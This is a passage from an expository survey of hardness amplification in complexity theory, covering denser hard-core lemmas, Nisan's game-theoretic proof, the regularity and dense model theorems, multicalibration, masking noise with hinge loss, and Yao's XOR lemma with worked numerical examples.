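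Holenstein therefore makes close decisions at random. Let φ be the largest lead among the inputs in this set, here 10%, and let a be the share of circuits that answer 1 minus the share that answer 0. The new circuit outputs 1 with probability 1/2 + a/(2φ), clipped to between 0 and 1. In the example, it is right 45% of the time where the lead is −1% and always right where the lead is at least 10%, which includes every input outside the set. On the set it is right 50.5% of the time on average, so it errs on 0.99δ of all inputs. In general, if the average lead on the set is positive, the circuit's accuracy there is above one half and its overall error is below δ.

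Some fixed value of the random number does at least as well as the average, so the final circuit needs no randomness. It outputs 1 when the share of votes for 1 exceeds a threshold, which need not be one half. Gopalan and colleagues use such a threshold vote in their version of the lemma. They trace the factor of 2 to the gap between the error rate and hinge loss, a convex penalty that learning algorithms often minimise instead of the error rate.

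The denser hard core comes with a larger loss in circuit size. Holenstein samples his collection from a larger pool, and the sample's votes must closely match the pool's on all 2ⁿ inputs at once. This takes about 2n/γ² circuits, or 8,000 for n = 40 and γ = 0.1. The resulting hard core is hard for circuits of size about γ²s/n, which Kumar compares with γ²s/ln(1/δ) for the best versions with density of order δ. For n = 40 and δ = 0.01, n is about nine times ln(1/δ).

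In a longer version of the paper, Holenstein (2004) also gives an efficient algorithm that builds the collection round by round. Whenever the density gets too low, the algorithm raises the lead at which inputs start to lose weight. The proof allows up to 1/(8γ²δ³) rounds, which is 12.5 million for δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.1.

### Restoring the density by projection

Barak and colleagues reach the same density in far fewer rounds. Like Kale's loop, theirs reduces the weights of the inputs that the new circuit got right, here by multiplying them by 1 − γ, and then moves to the nearest measure of density δ. This second step is a Bregman projection, which is a move to the nearest point of a convex set under a certain kind of distance, here relative entropy.

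To find the nearest measure, we multiply all weights by the same factor and lower any that exceed 1 to 1, choosing the smallest factor that restores the density. For example, suppose ten inputs must have a total weight of 5, but two have weight 0.95 and eight have weight 0.3, for a total of 4.3. Multiplying by 5/4.3 is not enough, because capping the two large weights at 1 leaves the total below 5. The right factor is 1.25, which gives two weights of 1 and eight of 0.375.

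There are too many inputs, 2ⁿ, to list all the weights, so the algorithm computes an input's weight only when needed, by running the earlier circuits on it. It finds the factor by binary search between 1 and 1/(1 − γ), using random inputs to estimate the density that each value produces. The resulting factor is approximate, but small errors barely affect the number of rounds. The number of random inputs needed is proportional to 1/(δγ⁴) and almost independent of n.

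With a majority vote, about 4 ln(1/δ)/γ² rounds are enough for a hard core of density δ. Barak and colleagues also sketch how to reach density 2δ by replacing the majority with Holenstein's vote. This needs no more rounds and avoids the factor of n in Holenstein's size loss.

The table compares the rules. The loss in circuit size is roughly the number of circuits in the vote. The density for Klivans and Servedio comes from Lu and colleagues. The last column uses δ = 0.01, γ = 0.1 and n = 40.

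| Rule | Density of the hard core | Circuits in the vote, ignoring constants | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | no guarantee | ln(1/δ)/γ² | 230 |
| Impagliazzo | δ | 1/(γ²δ²) | 500,000 |
| Klivans and Servedio | δ/2 | ln(1/δ)/γ² | 460, ignoring constants |
| SmoothBoost | δ | 1/(γ²δ) | 21,000 |
| Holenstein, sampled collection | 2δ | n/γ² | 8,000 |
| Barak and colleagues, majority vote | δ | ln(1/δ)/γ² | 1,800 |
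| Barak and colleagues, Holenstein's vote | 2δ | ln(1/δ)/γ² | 1,600 |

Recent algorithms still build on the projection step. *QuantumBoost* (2025), a booster for quantum computers, uses it to avoid SmoothBoost's step of adding up all the weights in every round. *Improved Replicable Boosting with Majority-of-Majorities* (2025) concerns learners whose output should barely depend on which sample they draw. Smooth weights help because no single example has much influence, and fewer rounds save data because each round draws a new sample.

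Freund showed early on that no booster for arbitrary classes can succeed with substantially fewer rounds. *Boosting with List-Decodable Codes* (2026) gives a booster that makes significantly fewer calls to the weak learner, but only for classes with a certain structure, such as small constant-depth circuits.

### Reading a hard core off a predictor

A hard core can also come from a single predictor p, where p(x) is the predicted probability that f(x) is 1. The predictor is multiaccurate if no circuit in the class correlates with its errors f(x) − p(x). Luca Trevisan, Madhur Tulsiani and Salil Vadhan showed in 2009 that when p is multiaccurate, the weights |f(x) − p(x)| form a hard core of density δ.

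Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy*, raise the density to 2δ by also requiring calibration. Among inputs with a predicted probability of 80%, for example, calibration means that 80% have the answer 1, so always answering 1 is wrong 20% of the time. If the inputs with answer 0 get weight 1 and those with answer 1 get weight 0.25, both answers have the same total weight, and the density within the group is 0.4, twice the error rate. To make such a measure hard for every circuit in the class, the paper uses a weighted form of multiaccuracy that counts uncertain predictions more heavily.

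Their final circuit combines about 1/(γ²δ²) smaller ones, or a million in the running example, ignoring constants. An earlier construction required calibration on every group of inputs that the class can pick out, and needed about 1/(γ¹²δ⁶) circuits, or 10²⁴. The new count is still well above the ln(1/δ)/γ² of Barak and colleagues, but the method gives an explicit formula for the hard core.

Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Defensive Boosting for Online Probabilistic Forecasting*, apply the same idea to a stream of yes-or-no outcomes that an adversary may choose. Their forecaster announces a probability before each outcome, and the weight of a round is the distance between that probability and the outcome. The average weight is then the forecaster's error rate. If the error stays high, the forecaster's mistakes form a dense hard core on which the weak predictors provably have almost no advantage.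 If the weak predictors have an advantage γ on every dense weighting, the error falls to ε after about 1/(γ²ε) rounds, up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm runs only one weak learner, and in the experiments, boosters that ran 100 weak learners took 20 to 66 times as long per round.

### The cost in samples

A smooth booster needs a weak learner only for smooth distributions. This is useful for classes such as DNF formulas (ORs of ANDs), which have such weak learners but no known weak learner that works under every distribution. However, the weaker requirement can increase the number of examples needed. Blanc and colleagues constructed classes that a weak learner can learn from m examples under any smooth distribution, but every learner needs about m/γ² examples to reach 99% accuracy on them under the uniform distribution. Existing smooth boosters match this number, up to logarithmic factors.

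If the weak learner works under every distribution, about m/γ examples are enough. With m = 1,000 and γ = 0.01, that is 100,000 examples instead of 10 million, ignoring constants.

The reason is that a weak learner can succeed on distributions over very few inputs only if the class is not too complex. Suppose the class contains functions with every possible pattern of answers on some set of d inputs, and examples are drawn uniformly from that set. A learner that has seen m of the answers can only guess the rest, so its accuracy is at most about 1/2 + m/(2d). An advantage of γ therefore requires d to be at most m/(2γ). By a standard result in learning theory, a number of examples proportional to the largest such d is enough to reach 99% accuracy. A weak learner for smooth distributions does not limit d in this way, because it may fail on small sets.

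The algorithm that needs only m/γ examples searches for any function in the class that fits the data, which can take far too long. The efficient boosters known for this setting need about m/γ² examples, and Blanc and colleagues leave open whether a faster algorithm can use only m/γ.

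## Deriving the same lemma from a two-player game

Nisan's proof of the hard-core lemma replaces the boosting loop with a theorem about two-player games. It is much shorter, but it shows only that a hard core exists, without giving a formula for it. The regularity lemma, a more general result, gives a formula and also connects the hard-core lemma to number theory and to research on fair prediction.

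### Nisan's game

One player picks a set containing a fraction δ of all inputs, and the other picks a circuit of size s′. Neither sees the other's choice. The circuit player's score is the circuit's accuracy on the set, which the set player tries to minimize. Each player may also choose at random, from a probability distribution over sets or over circuits.

By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, for any target score in a game of this kind, either the set player has a mixture that holds every circuit to the target or below, or the circuit player has a mixture that scores above the target against every set. For example, suppose the function is the majority of three bits, the set player picks a single input, and the circuit player picks x1, x2 or x3. If the set player chooses uniformly among the six inputs whose bits are not all equal, every bit has an accuracy of 2/3. If the circuit player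 chooses uniformly among the three bits, the answer is right with probability at least 2/3 on every input, so neither player can guarantee a better result than 2/3.

Nisan's proof sets the target at 1/2 + γ. In the first case, the set player's mixture is the hard core. Drawing a set from the mixture and then a random input from that set gives a distribution over inputs. This distribution is smooth because each input has at most 1/δ times its uniform probability under every set, and therefore under the mixture. No circuit of size s′ has an advantage above γ on it.

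In the second case, the circuit player has a mixture whose average accuracy is above 1/2 + γ on every set of density δ. Call an input weak if a random circuit from the mixture is right on it with probability below 1/2 + γ/2. The weak inputs must make up less than a fraction δ of all inputs, because otherwise the set player could choose a set made up entirely of them. Now take a set of density δ that contains all the weak inputs. Even if the circuits were always right on the rest of this set, the average could exceed 1/2 + γ only if the weak inputs made up less than δ(1 − 2γ)/(1 − γ) of all inputs, which is 0.89% for δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.1.

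We now draw circuits from the mixture and take their majority vote. By a Chernoff bound, a vote of 1,382 circuits errs on average on at most 0.1% of the inputs that are not weak. Some choice of 1,382 circuits therefore errs on less than 1% of all inputs, which contradicts δ-hardness. In general, 2 ln(1/(γδ))/γ² circuits are enough. Impagliazzo's loop may need 500,000 for the same γ and δ.

A drawback of this proof is that the minimax theorem does not construct the measure. Finding the best mixture of sets requires solving a linear program with a variable for every input, about 1.1 trillion when n = 40, and a constraint for every circuit of size s′. In the boosting proof, by contrast, anyone who has the list of circuits and knows f(x) can compute the weight of x.

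### Short lists and a measure for every advantage

The sampling step works in any game where one player's gain is the other's loss. Lipton and Young proved in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory* that each player has a nearly optimal mixture that chooses uniformly from a list whose length is logarithmic in the number of options open to the opponent.

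Lipton and Young applied this to functions that are hard only in the worst case. In their game, the first player picks single inputs. If no circuit of 40 million gates computes f on all 40-bit inputs, then there is a list of about 30 million inputs on which no circuit of 27,000 gates has an advantage above 0.2. They call such lists anti-checkers because the lists certify that small circuits can't compute f. But the list covers only about 0.003% of all inputs. To get a dense hard core, the proof must restrict the first player to dense sets and assume δ-hardness.

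Nisan's game fixes γ before play begins, so a different γ may lead to a different hard core. *A New Minimax Theorem for Randomized Algorithms* (2020) gives a single smooth distribution that works for every γ at once, with a limit on circuit size that depends on γ. The proof otherwise follows Nisan's closely. For δ = 0.01, ignoring constants, circuits of size s/460 have an advantage of at most 0.1 on this distribution, and circuits of size s/46,000 have an advantage of at most 0.01.

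### The regularity lemma

Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan (2008), in *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution*, start from any class of tests, such as all circuits of size s′. They prove that for every function f, however complicated, and every tolerance ε, there is a function p with values between 0 and 1 such that

- p is a simple combination of about 1/ε² tests from the class;
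- for every test t, the average of t(x)(f(x) − p(x)) over all inputs is between −ε and ε.

The function p is a simulator for f. The second condition is multiaccuracy, the property that gave a hard core in the previous section.

A simulator need not approximate f well. If f is a random function, the constant 1/2 passes every small test but gives no information about any particular value of f. In the four-bit example, f equals x1 XOR x2 when x3 and x4 are both 1, and x1 otherwise. Let p be 7/8 when x1 = 1 and 1/8 when x1 = 0. Although p ignores the other three bits, f − p has zero correlation with each bit, its negation and the constants.

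The bound on the number of tests comes from a short argument that Trevisan and colleagues adapt from Alan Frieze and Ravi Kannan's work on graphs. Start with p = 0. While some test t has an average of t(f − p) above ε, add εt to p; if the average is below −ε, subtract εt instead. Each step lowers the average of (f − p)² by more than 2ε² − ε² = ε². That average starts at 1 or less and can't be negative, so there are at most 1/ε² steps. The resulting p may fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Keeping it inside takes a longer argument, which pairs upward and downward moves as in Impagliazzo's elevator argument, and the bound becomes 8/ε².

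Trevisan and colleagues also prove the lemma with a game like Nisan's, in which one player picks a simple function and the other picks a test. If no mixture of simple functions passed every test, then by the minimax theorem some mixture of tests would distinguish f from every simple function. Sampling reduces this mixture to an average of a few tests. We then group the inputs by the rounded value of this average and let p equal the mean of f within each group. This p is simple, but the rounded average is constant on each group, so it cannot distinguish p from f, a contradiction.

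The simulator is larger than the tests it passes, which is unavoidable in general. Trevisan and colleagues describe functions f that have a correlation of at most 0.1 with every circuit of size S, although f has a circuit only slightly larger than nS. A simulator of size S cannot pass all tests of that larger size, because f is one of them and has a correlation of 1 with itself. *Supersimulators* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025) gets around this obstacle by letting the size of the tests depend on f, up to a bound that is the same for all functions. Its simulators pass tests polynomially larger than themselves, for any constant tolerance.

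### From a simulator to a hard core

To prove that the weights |f(x) − p(x)| form a hard core, Trevisan and colleagues must show that the weights are dense and that no small circuit has much advantage under them.

To bound the density from below, we draw a random threshold between 0 and 1 and answer 1 when p(x) is at least the threshold. The probability of a wrong answer on x is then |f(x) − p(x)|, so for some fixed threshold the error rate is at most the average weight. The simulator with this threshold is a fairly small circuit, so by δ-hardness it errs on at least a fraction δ of inputs. The average weight is therefore at least δ.

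To bound the advantage, let c be a circuit with outputs 0 and 1. The product (2c(x) − 1)(f(x) − p(x)) equals the weight of x if c is right on x, and minus the weight if c is wrong. The correlation of c with f under the weights is therefore the average of this product divided by the density. The second condition of the regularity lemma bounds the average, so the advantage is at most ε/δ. Choosing ε = γδ gives the lemma. In the running example, ε is 0.001, so ignoring constants, the simulator combines about a million tests, as many as in Impagliazzo's first proof.

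In the four-bit example, the 14 inputs that x1 predicts correctly each have weight 1/8, and the other two each have weight 7/8. The density is 0.22, and every predictor is right on exactly half the weight. Multiplying all the weights by 8/7 keeps them at or below 1 and raises the density to 1/4, or 2δ.

### The dense model theorem

The regularity lemma also yields a result now called the dense model theorem, which comes from additive combinatorics, the study of patterns such as arithmetic progressions in sets of numbers. Ben Green and Terence Tao used it to prove that the primes contain arbitrarily long arithmetic progressions. Endre Szemerédi had already proved this for every set of integers with positive density, but the density of the primes falls to zero, and they make up only about 3.8% of the numbers up to a trillion. Green and Tao placed the primes inside a set that looks random in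 the relevant ways, where the primes do have positive density, and then used the dense model theorem to transfer Szemerédi's result.

*Dense Subsets of Pseudorandom Sets* (Reingold, Trevisan and colleagues, 2008) states the theorem for general classes of tests. Let R be a pseudorandom set, meaning that no test distinguishes a random member of R from a random input. Let D be a subset containing a fraction δ of R. Then there is a set M, containing about a fraction δ of all inputs, such that no test distinguishes a random member of M from a random member of D.

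For example, let R be a million 40-bit strings produced by a pseudorandom generator, and let D be any 100,000 of them. D contains only one in 11 million 40-bit strings, but it has a model that contains about a tenth of all 40-bit strings. If D instead consists of the members of R that begin with 0, a natural model is the set of all 40-bit strings that begin with 0.

The proof from the regularity lemma takes a few steps. Let f be 1 on D and 0 on the rest of R, and apply the lemma with inputs drawn from R. The resulting simulator p has an average of δ on R, and since it is a combination of tests, it is also defined outside R. If R is pseudorandom against p as well, the average of p over all inputs is close to δ. So p is a measure of density about δ, and it serves as the model. For any test t, the average of t·p over all inputs is close to its average over R, which is close to the average of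 t·f over R. A test therefore distinguishes the model from D by at most a constant times ε/δ.

This proof requires R to be pseudorandom against combinations of tests, just as the hard-core lemma requires f to be hard for votes. In Green and Tao's original argument, which repeatedly splits the inputs into smaller groups, the model's complexity grows exponentially with 1/ε. Trevisan and colleagues reduce this to polynomial growth.

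### Multicalibration

Multicalibration is a stronger condition than multiaccuracy. Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced it in 2018 as a standard of fairness for algorithms that make predictions about people. It requires a predictor to be calibrated within every group in a chosen collection. For example, if people over 60 are one of the groups and the predictor gives 200 of them an 80% chance of repaying a loan, about 160 of those 200 must repay. Multiaccuracy compares only the average prediction with the average outcome in each group, so predictions that are too high for some members can cancel out predictions that are too low for others.

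Such a cancellation occurs in the four-bit example. When x1 = 1, the simulator predicts 7/8, but the true share of 1s is 100% among those inputs with x2 = 0 and 75% among those with x2 = 1. The errors for x1 = 0 are opposite, so they cancel these in any test that looks only at x2. A multicalibrated simulator predicts 1/2 when x3 and x4 are both 1, and x1 otherwise. The inputs where it predicts 1/2 are exactly the four inputs of the original hard core.

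In *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration*, Sílvia Casacuberta, Cynthia Dwork and Salil Vadhan use the condition to divide the inputs of any function f into about 1/ε pieces, which a fairly small circuit can tell apart. Within each piece that is not too small, the tests cannot distinguish f from a coin with a fixed bias. If the less common answer makes up a fraction b of a piece, the piece has its own hard core of density 2b. This requires no assumption that f is hard. If f is easy, nearly all the answers in a piece may be the same, which makes the hard cores tiny.

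Suppose that f is constant on a piece containing 90% of the inputs, takes its less common value on 10% of a piece containing 8%, and is evenly split on the remaining 2%. A circuit that identifies the piece and outputs f's more common value there errs on 0.8% + 1% = 1.8% of all inputs. The hard cores of the three pieces contain 0%, 1.6% and 2% of all inputs, for a total of 3.6%, which is twice the circuit's error. If f is δ-hard, such a circuit must err on at least a fraction δ of inputs, so the local hard cores combine into one of density at least 2δ.

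Reingold and colleagues had earlier divided the inputs in a similar way, but the complexity of their pieces could be exponential in 1/ε. Multicalibration algorithms avoid this by merging pieces as well as splitting them. Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan also prove a local version of the dense model theorem. For any two disjoint sets, they divide the inputs into pieces so that the tests cannot distinguish members of one set from members of the other within any piece that is large enough and not too unbalanced.

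### Hiding a function with noise

A hard-core measure changes how often each input x occurs but not its label f(x). Gopalan and colleagues instead keep the inputs uniform and flip the label of x with some probability η(x). They call this noise a masking channel if no predictor in the class does better than chance on the noisy labels.

A hard-core measure with weights μ(x) gives a masking channel that flips the label of x with probability η(x) = (1 − μ(x))/2. The channel keeps labels with weight 1 and replaces those with weight 0 by coin flips. If the measure has density 2δ, the channel flips a fraction 1/2 − δ of labels on average. A function in the class needs the most noise, with half its labels flipped, because any less would give one of the predictors an advantage. Harder functions need less noise, so the least noise that hides a function measures its hardness.

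In the four-bit example, the coin flips used earlier outside the hard core are one such channel. Another flips, with probability 3/7, each label that x1 predicts correctly and leaves the other two labels unchanged. Both flip 3/8 of the labels on average. This is the minimum because x1 is wrong on only 1/8 of the original labels and must be wrong on half of the noisy ones.

### Hinge loss and the factor of 2

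Gopalan and colleagues show that finding the densest hard core is equivalent to a standard problem in machine learning. Labels and predictions are +1 or −1. A weighted vote multiplies each prediction ci(x) by a coefficient λi and adds the results to give a score S(x). If the label is y, the hinge loss is 1 − S(x)y, or 0 if that is negative. The loss is 0 when the score has the right sign and an absolute value of at least 1. It is 1 when the score is 0, and 2 when the score has the wrong sign and an absolute value of 1. Regularisation adds a penalty, here ε times the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients.

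They prove that the smallest possible regularised hinge loss equals the largest density of a measure μ for which the average of μ(x)c(x)y is between −ε and ε for every predictor c. Since μ(x) lies between 0 and 1, the hinge loss on x is at least μ(x)(1 − S(x)y). Averaged over all inputs, this lower bound equals the density of μ minus the sum of λi times the average of μ(x)ci(x)y. Each of those averages is at most ε in size, so every vote's hinge loss plus penalty is at least the density of any hard core μ. Convex duality, which extends the minimax theorem, shows that the best vote attains the largest of these lower bounds.

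In the four-bit example, the vote consisting of x1 alone has hinge loss 0 on 14 inputs and 2 on the other two, for an average of 1/4. With ε = 0.05, its regularised loss is 0.3, so no measure that meets the condition can have a density above 0.3. Impagliazzo's loop stopped at a measure with weight 0.2 on the 14 inputs and 1 on the other two. For this measure, the average for x1 is (2.8 − 2)/16 = 0.05, the largest value allowed, and the density is 0.3, the highest possible for this tolerance.

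The density 2δ follows from comparing hinge loss with the ordinary error rate, or 0-1 loss. A classifier can clip the score to the range from −1 to 1, draw a threshold uniformly at random from the same range, and answer +1 if the score is above it. Its chance of error is then at most half the hinge loss. For example, if the score is 0.4 and the true label is +1, the hinge loss is 0.6 and the threshold exceeds 0.4 with probability 0.3. Some fixed threshold does at least as well as the random one does on average.

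So if every thresholded vote errs on at least a fraction δ of inputs, then every vote has hinge loss at least 2δ, and by duality there is a hard core of density 2δ. In a 2008 paper on learning from arbitrary labels, Adam Kalai and colleagues had used the same rounding argument to reach the best possible error instead of twice that.

A function may have a denser hard core than its error rate guarantees. In the four-bit example, the best vote's error rate of 1/16 guarantees a density of only 1/8, but no vote has a hinge loss below 1/4.

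### More than two labels

With two labels, several ways of hiding a function are equivalent. Gopalan and colleagues show that they are no longer equivalent with k ≥ 3 labels, and that each corresponds to its own version of hinge loss. The table gives the guarantees, ignoring small error terms, when every suitable combination of predictors errs on at least a fraction δ of inputs.

| Way of hiding the labels | Two labels | k labels, k ≥ 3 | k = 10, δ = 0.5 |
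|---|---|---|---|
| a measure on which the labels look uniformly random | density at least 2δ | no guarantee | none |
| noise that makes the labels look uniformly random on all inputs | keeps the true label with probability at least 1/2 + δ | at least 4δ/k | 0.2 |
| substitute labels that look like the true ones | differ from the true ones with probability at least 2δ | at least kδ/(k − 1) | 0.56 |

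The first guarantee no longer holds because a predictor may be able to rule out one label but not identify the right one among the rest. Suppose there are ten labels, and for each input a predictor can exclude one wrong label but must guess among the other nine. It is wrong 8/9 of the time, so the function is very hard. But under any measure on the inputs, the excluded label is never the right one, so the labels do not look uniformly random. The same problem arises for boosting in Schapire's example with three answers.

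Noise that depends on the label can still hide such a function. If the label is 1 or 2 with equal probability and never one of the other eight, the channel can keep it a fifth of the time and otherwise replace it with one of those eight at random. All ten labels then occur equally often. This example matches the 0.2 in the table, so the bound cannot be improved in general. The bound is weak, however, because a channel that ignores the true label and outputs a random one keeps it with probability 1/k, so the guarantee is useful only when δ is above 1/4.

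A hard function always has substitute labels, but they are weaker evidence of hardness. When there are only two possible labels, flipping the answers on a hard core of density 2δ produces substitutes, because no predictor does better than chance there before or after the flip. When there are more, substitutes that differ from the true labels on a fraction δ of inputs prove only that predictors err on at least a fraction δ/2 of inputs.

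The best channel may depend on how one measures noise. Gopalan and colleagues use calibration and a weighted form of multiaccuracy to build one simulator that works for many measures. It predicts a probability for each of the k labels, and the channel moves the excess from labels above 1/k to labels below it. For example, if the predicted probabilities of four labels are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the channel moves 15 percentage points from the first and 5 from the second to the last two. All four then have 25%, and the channel leaves 80% of the labels unchanged. The simulator combines about ln(k)/ε² functions, most of them built from predictors in the class.

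Noise inside the hard core has the opposite effect from noise outside it. If we replace the labels on the hard core with coin flips, no predictor in the class can distinguish the result from f, although the new labels contain true randomness. Complexity theorists say that f has pseudoentropy, meaning that its labels look more random than they are. *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* (Hu and Vadhan, 2025) showed that a single simulator can establish this for many measures of randomness at once, a result that inspired the universal channel.

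## Combining independent copies with XOR

A function can be hard on a hard-core set but easy on most of its inputs. Yao's XOR lemma turns such a function into one that is hard on almost all inputs. The new function takes k independent random inputs and returns the XOR of f's values on them, f(x1) ⊕ … ⊕ f(xk). One wrong answer among the k makes the XOR wrong, so a solver that usually computes f correctly may do little better than guessing on the XOR.

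Kabanets and Akbari (2011), in *Hardness Amplification*, give this version. If f is δ-hard for size s, then for every ε above 0, no circuit of size s′ has correlation above (1 − 2δ)ᵏ + ε with the XOR of k copies. Here s′ is s multiplied by a polynomial in ε and δ. Since correlation is twice the advantage, these circuits succeed with probability at most 1/2 + (1 − 2δ)ᵏ/2 + ε/2.

### Independent guesses

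Suppose a solver guesses each f(xi) separately, and each guess is wrong with probability δ, independently of the others. The XOR of the k guesses is right exactly when the number of wrong guesses is even. Let a right guess count as +1 and a wrong one as −1. The product of the k values is then +1 when the XOR is right and −1 when it is wrong. Each value averages (1 − δ) − δ = 1 − 2δ, and for independent values the average of the product is the product of the averages. So the correlation between the XOR of the guesses and the true XOR is (1 − 2δ)ᵏ.

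Cryptographers call this the piling-up lemma. Mitsuru Matsui introduced it in 1993 in a method for attacking ciphers. He looked for equations between bits inside a cipher that hold noticeably more or less than half the time. He then combined them so that the intermediate bits cancelled, and used the lemma to estimate how often the combined equation holds. The bits in a real cipher are not fully independent, so the estimate is only approximate.

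If the guesses have different accuracies, their correlations multiply in the same way. If one guess is a coin flip, its correlation is zero, so the XOR of all the guesses is also a coin flip.

For δ = 0.05, the formula gives the following values.

| Copies | Correlation, 0.9ᵏ | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.905 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.674 |
| 20 | 0.122 | 0.561 |
| 50 | 0.0052 | 0.5026 |

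With 50 copies, the solver makes 2.5 mistakes on average, and an even number of mistakes is barely more likely than an odd number. If δ is 0.01 instead, it takes about 260 copies to bring the success rate down to 0.5026.

### Circuits that see all the inputs together

The calculation above covers only solvers that treat the inputs separately. A circuit for the XOR receives all k inputs at once and returns a single bit. It need not compute a guess for any particular f(xi), and how it handles one input may depend on the others.

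Guessing each copy's value separately and XORing the guesses is not always the best way to predict the XOR, even though the inputs are independent. *The dream XOR lemma is false* (Viola, 2026) gives a function whose XOR can be predicted more accurately than this. A proof of the XOR lemma therefore has to deal directly with circuits that read all the inputs together.

The XOR is at least as hard to predict as f. Suppose a circuit C predicts f(x) ⊕ f(y) with correlation c. Fix y at the value a for which C does best, and flip C's output if f(a) = 1. The resulting circuit predicts f(x) with correlation at least c. The single bit f(a) can be hardwired into the circuit, however hard f is to compute.

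For δ = 0.05, this argument limits the correlation for two copies to 0.9, the same as for one copy. The hard part is to lower the limit to about 0.81.

### The proof from the hard-core lemma

Let H be a hard-core set of density 2δ. On H, small circuits predict f about as well as they would a coin flip. If at least one of the k inputs is in H, the XOR therefore includes something close to a coin flip, and a small circuit should predict the XOR correctly about half the time. The probability that all k inputs are outside H is (1 − 2δ)ᵏ, the same expression as in the piling-up lemma. For δ = 0.05, H contains 10% of the inputs, and the probability that all k random inputs are outside H is 35% for k = 10 and 0.5% for k = 50.

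Bogdanov and Trevisan remark that this sketch leads to a simple formal proof, although it may look completely unsound because f is not random on H. Suppose no circuit of size s′ + 1 has correlation above ε with f on H, but some circuit C of size s′ has correlation above (1 − 2δ)ᵏ + ε with the XOR.

- Even if C is always right when all the inputs miss H, these cases contribute at most (1 − 2δ)ᵏ to its correlation. So C must have a correlation above ε on the remaining cases, in which at least one input lands in H.
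- Sort the remaining cases by which positions land in H. For k = 3, one group has the first and third inputs in H and the second outside it. In at least one group, C has a correlation above ε.
- In that group, pick a position that lands in H and fix the inputs in all other positions at the values on which C does best. C still has a correlation above ε, and the input x in the chosen position is uniformly random in H.
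- The other inputs are now constants, so the XOR equals either f(x) or its opposite. Reversing C's output if necessary, which takes one gate, gives a circuit of size s′ + 1 that predicts f on H with a correlation above ε. This contradicts the choice of H.

If the hard core is a measure instead of a set, the same proof works if we count each input x as landing in it with probability equal to its weight.

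The XOR step adds only one gate, so almost all of the size loss comes from the hard-core lemma. That loss depends on δ and ε but not on k, because the same H works for any number of copies. For δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the advantage on H is γ = 0.005. The best versions of the hard-core lemma then lose a factor of about ln(1/δ)/γ², or 120,000, ignoring constants. Circuits of size s/120,000 therefore have a success rate of at most 0.5026 + 0.005 = 0.5076 on the XOR of 50 copies. Adding more copies lowers only the first term, and reducing ε to 0.001 makes the circuits another 100 times smaller.

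The number of copies needed depends on the density of H. Bogdanov and Trevisan use a hard core of density δ, for which the probability that all k inputs miss H is (1 − δ)ᵏ. For 50 copies at δ = 0.05, that is 7.7%, compared with 0.5% for density 2δ. Reaching the same bound with density δ takes about twice as many copies, which is one reason Holenstein's factor-of-2 improvement in density is useful.

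The four-bit example, in which f equals x1 outside a hard core of density 1/4, shows that the main term (1 − 2δ)ᵏ can be exact. The best single-bit predictor, x1, has correlation 3/4 with f, and no single bit has any correlation with f on the hard core. For two independent inputs x and y, the natural joint predictor is x1 ⊕ y1. It is always right when both inputs lie outside the hard core, which happens with probability 9/16, and right half the time otherwise, so its correlation is 9/16. By the proof above, no joint predictor can do better if it reduces to a single bit of one input, the negation of such a bit, or a constant whenever the other input is fixed.

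### Why the inputs must be independent

If both copies of f receive the same input, their XOR is always 0, so a circuit that always answers 0 is never wrong, however hard f is. This holds even though each input on its own is uniformly random. With k copies of one input x, the XOR is 0 if k is even and f(x) if k is odd, so extra copies never make the problem harder than f.

The lemma can also fail when the inputs are similar but not identical. Suppose f is 0.05-hard and flipping the last bit of an input changes f's value only 2% of the time. If the second input is the first with its last bit flipped, a circuit that always outputs 0 computes the XOR of the two values correctly 98% of the time. Small circuits compute f correctly at most 95% of the time, so the XOR is easier than f.

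The hard-core proof uses independence twice. First, it multiplies the probabilities that each input misses H. Identical inputs either all miss H or all land in it, so the probability that they all miss stays at 1 − 2δ for every k. Second, the proof fixes all inputs except one, which must remain random. If one input is a copy of another, fixing either fixes both. The lemma still holds for some carefully chosen correlated inputs.

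Independent inputs x and y are sometimes equal by chance, in which case f(x) ⊕ f(y) = 0. Viola points out that for every f on n bits, a circuit can answer 0 when x = y and flip a coin otherwise, which gives it a correlation of 2⁻ⁿ with f(x) ⊕ f(y), or about one in a trillion for n = 40. This strategy requires no knowledge of f, and a solver that guessed f(x) and f(y) separately could not use it.

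### Levin's proof

Levin's proof starts with two copies and shows that a good predictor for f(x) ⊕ f(y) would give a better predictor for f than δ-hardness allows. It does not use a hard core. Levin suggested writing the answers as +1 and −1, so that XOR becomes multiplication, and Goldreich and colleagues remark on how much this simplifies the statements and proofs.

Let p = 1 − 2δ be the highest correlation that circuits of size s can have with f, and let C be a smaller circuit that has correlation c with f(x)f(y). For each x, let t(x) be the average of C(x, y)f(y) over all y. This is the correlation between f and C with its first input fixed at x. Fixing this input doesn't make C larger, so t(x) lies between −p and p.

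The average of f(x)t(x) over all x is c. Since t(x)/p lies between −1 and 1, (1 + t(x)/p)/2 is a valid probability. Suppose a circuit of size s could answer +1 with this probability and −1 otherwise. Its average answer on each x would be t(x)/p, so its correlation with f would be c/p. This can't be more than p, so c would be at most p².

However, to calculate t(x) exactly, a circuit would have to average over all 2ⁿ values of y and know f(y) for each. Levin's circuit instead averages over a random sample of y values, with f(y) for each one built into the circuit. In Radhakrishnan's version, about 1/ε² samples are enough to show that c is at most p² + ε for circuits of size about ε²s. With p = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, circuits of size about s/10,000 have a correlation of at most 0.82 with the XOR of two copies.

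Applying this result to its own output would double the number of copies each time, but each doubling would also shrink the circuits by another factor of 1/ε². With ε = 0.01, the six doublings needed for 64 copies would shrink them by a factor of 10²⁴.

Levin avoids this by adding one copy at a time. Let x be the new input and y the earlier ones. The proof uses the hardness of the earlier XOR only to bound t(x), which takes one run of C on (x, y) with x fixed, so C can be almost as large as the circuits for which the earlier XOR is hard. The proof runs C on many samples only when it builds a predictor for the new copy of f, and that copy is always hard for circuits of the full size s. The 1/ε² loss therefore does not multiply from one step to the next.

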